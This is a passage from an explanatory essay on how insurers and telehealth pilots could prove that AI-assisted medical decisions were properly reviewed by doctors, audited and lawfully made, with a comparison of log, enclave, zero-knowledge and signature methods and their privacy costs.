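The cases were simulated and no patient suffered from the mistakes, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual. But the models were also wrong far more often than an insurer's model should be, and a doctor who has seen 500 sensible refusals in a row has more reason to trust the next one.

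The patient also can't tell whether her doctor was free to disagree. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases each had cleared. In Utah, where the state is testing AI systems that renew prescriptions, doctors must check Legion Health's first 250 renewals. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, they must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time, which allows four disagreements, before the company can move on to looser checks. A reviewer whose employer wants looser checks therefore has a reason to hesitate before recording a fifth disagreement.

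Finally, a doctor can hand her device and PIN to an assistant or a program, and the resulting sign-offs would be indistinguishable from her own.

### Making a rubber stamp harder to use

The most direct remedy for deference to the model is to have the doctor decide first. She reads the file, commits to "pay" or "refuse" with a short reason, and only then sees the model's score. Timestamps on her decision and on the score's release prove the order. If she changes her mind, both verdicts stay in the record.

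Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional finding before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore makes doctors more independent but not necessarily more accurate. It can also be unpopular. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance, but people liked the most effective designs least.

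More independence is still valuable to a patient who wants proof that the doctor judged independently. But a doctor in a hurry can commit to "refuse" every time without reading anything, or find out the score from a colleague. Reading every file from scratch also uses up most of the time the model was supposed to save.

An auditor can catch the doctor who always commits to "refuse" by planting made-up claims in the queue. Each comes with a proposed refusal that is clearly wrong, and the auditor counts how many of these refusals the doctor stops. US airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of bags. The auditor publishes a commitment to the list of planted claims beforehand, so that nobody can later dispute which claims were planted.

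Suppose the auditor plants 30 fake claims, each containing a mistake that a doctor who reads the file notices 80% of the time. A doctor who reads every file should stop about 24 of them. One who opens a tenth of the files should stop two or three, and has only an 8% chance of stopping none. At five minutes a file, the test takes each doctor two and a half hours. It fails if the doctor can recognise the planted claims, for instance because the hospital doesn't exist or the mistake is too obvious. An insurer that plants its own claims has an incentive to make them easy to spot. Staff may also resent being tested in secret.

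The insurer could also publish how often its doctors overrule the model and how long they spend on each case. An average of 1.2 seconds would show that they aren't reviewing the cases. A low override rate could mean either that the doctors are lazy or that the model is excellent. Independent doctors could review a random sample of the signed refusals to find out which. If the independent doctors would have paid 5% of those claims, but the insurer's own doctors overrule the model in only 0.1% of cases, the insurer's doctors are not really reviewing its decisions.

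Both figures are easy to manipulate once they matter. A doctor can leave a file open without reading it, and an insurer can tell its doctors to overrule the model on 3% of claims and to choose the cheapest ones. Timing every doctor's work also puts pressure on honest staff, some of whom can settle an easy case in 20 seconds. It would be better to publish the full range of times than an average, along with the number of decisions signed under each anonymous tag, without singling out individual doctors. However the insurer reports the times, those counts would show if one person had signed more refusals than anyone could properly consider, such as 60,000 in a month.

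All of these measures describe the doctors in general. A patient who learns that her insurer's doctors stop 24 of 30 planted mistakes has good reason to think somebody probably read her file, but she has no proof.

### What the law asks

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and is based "solely" on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, with stricter conditions for health data. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

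A signature doesn't automatically take a decision out of Article 22. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 concerned a bank that refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The override rate is therefore legally relevant too. If the insurer buys its scores from a vendor and its doctors follow them 99.9% of the time, the vendor may be the one that has to comply.

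Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. European Parliament Research explains in *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) that the EU has now adopted the amendment postponing these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties are unchanged for the listed uses. Like the Act's logging duties, the oversight duties may not cover the patient's case.

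California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, fits the patient's case best. It forbids health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other health professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues can make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment, so Cigna's point about timing would not be a defence under it.

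None of these laws prescribes a form of evidence or a minimum review time. An insurer can comply using paper signatures if its doctors are careful, and even flawless cryptographic sign-offs don't guarantee compliance. When ProPublica described PXDX to Maryland's insurance regulator, the regulator replied that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to meet the state's requirements. The regulator would have had to investigate to find out whether this was happening.

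### A claim that expires

Even a true claim that a person approves each decision can soon become outdated. In autumn 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health to let an AI write initial prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third, a doctor reviews a sample weekly. The pilot ends in October 2027.

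The claim that a doctor approves every prescription is therefore true for the 80th patient but false for the 300th, even though both use the same app from the same company. This is unsurprising, since the service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), which pays for little of a doctor's time.

A proof of approval here has to include the patient's stage as well as the doctor's signature. For the 80th patient, the signature's timestamp must be earlier than the time the prescription went out. For the 300th, it should be later, but by no more than about a day. For the 900th, there may be no signature, and its absence proves nothing. So the company has to number patients as they join, in a log it can't rearrange. Otherwise it could move a patient with a missing approval into a later stage. For the weekly samples, it should have to finalize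 the list of prescriptions before anyone chooses which ones the doctor will see.

Someone also has to set the rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must approve any change in writing and sign it. If the state published a dated hash of each version of the protocol, a patient could prove which rules applied on the day of her prescription.

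An older Utah pilot suggests that this would be useful. Since early 2026, the company Doctronic has been using AI to renew existing prescriptions, also in three phases. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason in April, but it will no longer apply when phase two begins. The officials wrote that in phase two a clinician must review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases. A patient in phase two would want to know which account is right.

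Results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so they did not approve everything. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, which raised the share of recommendations that at least one doctor found appropriate to 97%. The second review could only raise that share, because it did not cover renewals the first doctor had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since begun an independent review.

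## Joining the proofs for one decision, and what they give away

To prove all four of its claims about one refusal, the insurer has to combine evidence about the training, the audit, the model and the doctor's approval. The patient then has to check that all the evidence concerns the same model and the same insurance claim.

### The record of one refusal

Suppose the insurer has kept everything it should. Its record of the refusal has eight parts:

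1. The training record commits to the training data and the finished weights.
2. The audit certificate gives the tests, the result and the version tested.
3. The version commitment covers the weights, precision, system prompt, tools and settings of version 4.2.
4. The input is the patient's file.
5. The model's output is her score, with a proof or attestation of how the model produced it.
6. The business rules turn the score into a proposed decision. For example, the insurer pays if the score is at least 0.5, unless her policy excludes the treatment.
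7. The sign-off is the doctor's approval.
8. The letter tells the patient the result and the reasons.

Each part could be genuine and the record could still prove nothing, because the parts might belong to different models or patients. Shared hashes rule this out:

| Parts | Hash they share | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training record and version | Weights | The proof about the training data concerns another model |
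| Audit certificate and version | Complete version | The insurer audits one model and uses another |
| Version and score | Complete version | Another model produced the score |
| File and score | Patient's file | The score belongs to another patient |
| Score and business rules | Score | The insurer applied its rules to a different score |
| File and sign-off | Patient's file | The doctor and the model read different files |
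| Business rules and sign-off | Proposed decision | The doctor approved something else |
| Sign-off and letter | Text of the letter | The letter gives reasons the doctor never saw |

The link between the audit and the version is easy to get wrong. Suppose the auditor tested an integer version of the model and the insurer's server runs a floating-point one. Both proofs are valid, but they contain different hashes, and the patient can't tell from the hashes whether the models are nearly identical or unrelated.

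If the insurer doesn't use the audited version of the model, it needs evidence of how it converted that version into the one it uses. The enclave system PAL\*M can attest to a conversion by signing the hashes of the model before and after. Chantasantitam and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B in 813 seconds with the attestation and 774 seconds without it. The attestation proves only where the compressed model came from.

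### Joining different kinds of hash

Two proofs about the same weights may also contain different values because they use different kinds of commitment. An enclave typically reports an ordinary hash of the weights file, while a zero-knowledge proof often needs a polynomial commitment.

Someone who can see the file can calculate both values and sign a statement that they belong together. PAL\*M does this inside an enclave for datasets. It took about five and a half minutes for roughly 740,000 records, but the owner has to do it only once per dataset.

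If nobody else may see the file, the prover can recompute the ordinary hash inside the zero-knowledge proof. In tests reported in *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024), this made proofs for two small image models take 18 to 27 times as long, and proofs for larger models ran out of memory.

Their own method needs much less computation if the published value is a suitable polynomial commitment. For example, a model with the weights 3, 1 and 2 is treated as the polynomial 3 + x + 2x², which equals 58 at a random point such as x = 5. The prover calculates this value inside the proof, from the weights it actually used, and shows that the published commitment gives the same value at that point. If it had used the weights 3, 1 and 4, the value inside the proof would be 108 and the check would fail. The prover has to fix its weights before it learns the random point, and a random mask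 keeps the value secret. For GPT-2, this method added 8 to 14% to the proving time.

### Updates and withdrawn certificates

Suppose the insurer rewrites the system prompt in May. The training record still applies because the weights haven't changed, but the audit certificate no longer does because the version hash is different. If the insurer builds the version hash as a Merkle root over the version's components, it can prove that only the prompt changed. The auditor can then decide how much of the audit to repeat.

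Certificates can also become invalid. Suppose the auditor discovers a mistake in her tests and withdraws the certificate on 10 June, and the insurer refuses the claim on 12 June. Her signature on the certificate still passes every check. The patient therefore needs evidence that the certificate, the doctor's licence and the keys of everyone who signed were all valid on the day of the refusal. Each issuer could publish a signed, dated list of everything it has withdrawn, and the insurer could include the hash of each list for that day in its record.

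If the auditor instead withdraws the certificate on 14 June, the insurer will have relied on it in good faith, but the patient would still have good reason to demand a new decision.

Enclaves have a particular problem with freshness. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, whoever operates the machine can restore an enclave to an earlier state, erasing everything it has recorded since. An enclave that had learned of the withdrawal on 10 June could then accept the certificate again. Some systems prevent this by having enclaves on several machines jointly track the latest state. Others use a blockchain, but researchers have found these designs are often flawed and correct ones can be slow.

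### Frameworks for the whole life of a model

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, divide a model's lifecycle into six stages: collecting data, preparing it, training, evaluation, use, and the later removal of data. They found cryptographic methods for most of these stages, but as of March 2025 nobody had built a system that joined them all. In particular, existing systems couldn't fully verify how raw data became a training dataset. There was also no general standard for distributing zero-knowledge proofs, so proofs from different suppliers might not be compatible.

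*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) joins the stages with enclaves instead. Software on the training machine hashes everything that enters or leaves a stage and signs a record of what happened in between. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain from the finished model back to the data. A public log based on Sigstore's Rekor stores the records. Before a new stage begins, Atlas checks the signatures and hashes of its inputs, the chain of records behind them, and how the earlier stages ran.

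The prototype tracked the fine-tuning of BERT, a language model from 2018, and of a model that ranks search results. It slowed training by less than 8%, and reusing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary. Atlas had limited support for GPUs, and its users have to trust the operator of the log. Chantasantitam and colleagues, who built a competing system, add that Atlas hashes whole files, so someone who controls the disk might change the data after it is hashed and before it is used.

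PAL\*M's attestations can form a similar chain. Its reports on training, evaluation and individual answers all contain the model's hash, so a verifier can match them.

Neither system covers the steps after the model. The insurer would have to add its own links for the business rules, the doctor and the letter.

### Valid proofs about false files

Suppose the insurer pays for back surgery only after six weeks of physiotherapy. The patient has had six weeks, but the file the model reads shows only two. The model scores that file correctly, the doctor reads it carefully, and every proof in the record is valid.

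The hospital signs the record when creating it, and the proof of the score includes a check of this signature. If the insurer changed six weeks to two, the check would fail. If the signature covers the whole file, the check would also fail if the insurer left out a page.

If the hospital typed the wrong number, the mistake stays in the signed record. The patient now has to trust the hospital, its staff and the security of its key. The hospital isn't neutral, since it gets paid if the insurer approves the surgery. But the signature at least shows her where the error arose, and the hospital can't deny having sent that number.

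Hospitals' websites generally don't sign the records they display. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a way around this, using services called oracles that prove data came from a particular website. Websites encrypt data in transit with a key they share with the user, so a user who holds that key could forge the data she shows to others. Oracles prevent this in one of three ways:

- An enclave fetches the page for her.
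- She and the oracle each hold part of the key.
- Her connection to the website runs through the oracle.

The last option is simpler and faster than splitting the key, but it is more vulnerable to attacks on the network. The patient could use an oracle to prove what the hospital's website shows about her physiotherapy. This would be useful evidence if the insurer had a different number, though it wouldn't prove that the website is right.

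The model also may not read the file in the form the hospital signed. The insurer might shrink an X-ray or convert a scanned page to text. Either change alters the hash, so the insurer has to prove the conversion too. For images, this has become practical. Balan and colleagues describe an early system that took 306 seconds to prove a simple edit to a 128 × 128 pixel image. A later one can prove the redaction of an ultra-high-definition image in under a second. If another AI model summarised the file first, the summary needs a version commitment and a proof of its own.

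Tools raise the same problem. If version 4.2 looks up medical guidelines while it works, the results become part of its input. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that users can't see the steps that run on a provider's machines, so a dishonest provider could swap the model or make up a tool's results. They propose a single proof that covers the whole sequence of model answers and tool calls.

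### Decisions outside the model

The insurer makes some of its most important choices before the model runs. Suppose it pays most claims automatically and sends the rest to version 4.2, which approves the same share, 70%, of women's and men's claims. An audit of the model finds no gap. But if the insurer sends 40% of women's claims to the model and only 20% of men's, it ends up paying 88% of women's claims and 94% of men's.

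To prove how it selected the claims, the insurer has to commit to its selection rule, log every claim before applying the rule, and prove that each claim went where the rule required. It can prove in the same way that it followed its business rules. The selection rule and the business rules are usually short programs, so these proofs take very little computation compared with a proof of the model's answer.

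This works only for rules that a computer can apply. Kroll and colleagues recognise that laws are often ambiguous because nobody could agree on a precise version. Company policies can be just as vague. If the policy is to send "unusual" claims to a special team, an employee can sign each choice, but nobody can prove that she followed the policy. The record also won't show whether a manager phoned the doctor and asked for more refusals.

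### What the proofs give away

The insurer wanted proofs so that it could keep its system secret. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights, but the rest of the record can reveal a lot.

Unsalted hashes are the most obvious leak. PAL\*M's attestations contain unsalted hashes of the question and the answer. If the answer is a score from 0 to 1 with three decimal places, anyone who sees the attestation can find the score by hashing all 1,001 possible values and comparing the results.

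Salts prevent this but can break the links between the parts. If the insurer uses a new salt for the patient's file in each part of the record, the hashes no longer match. If it always uses the same salt for the same file, an outsider who sees the hash in two claims can tell that both claims concern the same patient. A sensible compromise is to use a separate salt for each file in each claim, so that the hashes match within a record but not between records.

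Many zero-knowledge proofs reveal the model's architecture, and proofs of training usually reveal the training method too. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check such proofs privately and issue a certificate. That would protect the insurer's secrets, but the patient would have to trust the regulator.

Sizes and times can also reveal information. Proofs about longer files take longer, so an unusually slow proof suggests a long medical history. A public log also shows how many decisions the insurer makes and when. The insurer could publish one root a day and add dummy entries to disguise the total. But dummy entries would also make missing claims harder to notice, so a regulator would need to know which entries are real.

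Some proofs each leak a little information, and the leaks add up. Lycklama and colleagues describe several systems in which every proof reveals a value calculated from the committed secret, so someone with enough proofs could reconstruct the secret. One of these systems is meant for biobanks, which would commit to people's genetic data once and use it in many studies.

FlashProve has a similar problem and deals with it by regularly making a new commitment to the same weights. This protects the weights, but the audit certificate still contains the old commitment, so the insurer has to prove that both commitments contain the same model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that avoids this. The provider fixes the weights once, when it publishes the commitment, and hides every value that depends on them with new randomness in each proof. It can then produce any number of proofs without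 replacing the commitment.

Even with a perfect proof, someone who can send a model enough questions can learn about its weights or training data from the answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites an estimate that copying one layer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $8,000. The insurer's model is less exposed than a public chatbot, because patients send few claims and can't easily invent files that carry a hospital's signature.

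The insurer could reduce the risk further by telling patients only "paid" or "refused" instead of the exact score. But a patient who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know more. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice suggested explaining how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation necessarily reveals something about the model. Cryptography can't remove this conflict, so someone has to decide how much of the model to reveal for the sake of the patient's rights.

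### Showing different people different parts

Selective disclosure lets the insurer show the patient, the regulator and a court only the parts of the record each one needs, and prove that all the parts come from the same record.

It does this with a Merkle tree over the eight parts, each with its own salt, and publishes the root in its log. To disclose one part, it hands over that part with its salt and an inclusion proof. For this refusal, the insurer might divide the record as follows:

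- The patient sees her file, the audit result, the version hash and the letter, with a proof that a licensed doctor signed before the insurer sent it.
- The regulator also sees the business rules, the selection rule and the doctor's name, and can test the model in confidence.
- A court can order the insurer to open any part that matters to the dispute, including the training data.

Sometimes revealing even one part would disclose too much. The insurer can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show a single fact about that part, such as that the score was below 0.5. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of a borrower who proves that her bank's website lists a credit score above 700, without revealing her address or social security number. Such proofs can be fast. Lycklama and colleagues tested an age check based on data from a 64-kilobyte web page. The proof took about 0.6 seconds with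 their method, compared with 71 seconds when it had to recompute an ordinary hash of the page.

Selective disclosure also lets the insurer choose what to leave out. If one doctor approved the refusal and another objected, the insurer could show the patient only the approval. The record should therefore have a fixed format with a place for every opinion, so that she can tell when one has been withheld and ask a court to open it. The insurer also has to assume that people who hold different parts of the record, such as a patient and a journalist, will put them together.

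### The methods compared

The costs below come from different models and machines, so they give only a rough idea of how the methods compare.

| Method | Whom the patient must trust | What it exposes | Cost | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Enough independent witnesses | Number and timing of decisions | A few hundred bytes per check | A false entry, or a decision nobody logged |
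| Secure enclave | The chipmaker and whoever has access to the machine | Source code of the program around the model | About 1 to 3% slower answers on recent GPUs | A report forged with a stolen key |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Whoever checked the proof system | Usually the architecture | 70 to 95 times the work of running the model | A missing equation, or a false file |
| Re-running a sample | The auditor | Weights and sampled files, to the auditor | Repeating a few hundred cases | A handful of cases on another model |
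| Statistical tests from outside | Whoever holds the reference answers | Only the model's answers | Under a dollar per test | Mild compression |
| Checking training steps during the run | The recording software and the auditor | Weights, to the auditor | Up to 19% more training time | A few steps on undeclared data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The regulator, if the proof is interactive | Usually the training method | 22 minutes for 100 decision trees; impractical for large language models | Paraphrased messages in the data |
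| Zero-knowledge audit | The auditor's choice of test cases | Usually the architecture | About 15 days on one GPU for 10,000 short cases | Claims that no longer resemble the test cases |
| Doctor's sign-off | The medical register and the software that shows the file | The doctor's name, unless she signs anonymously | A few minutes of the doctor's time | A doctor who signs without reading |
| Signed source data | The hospital and its staff | Where the patient had treatment | New signing software at each hospital | A mistake in the original file |
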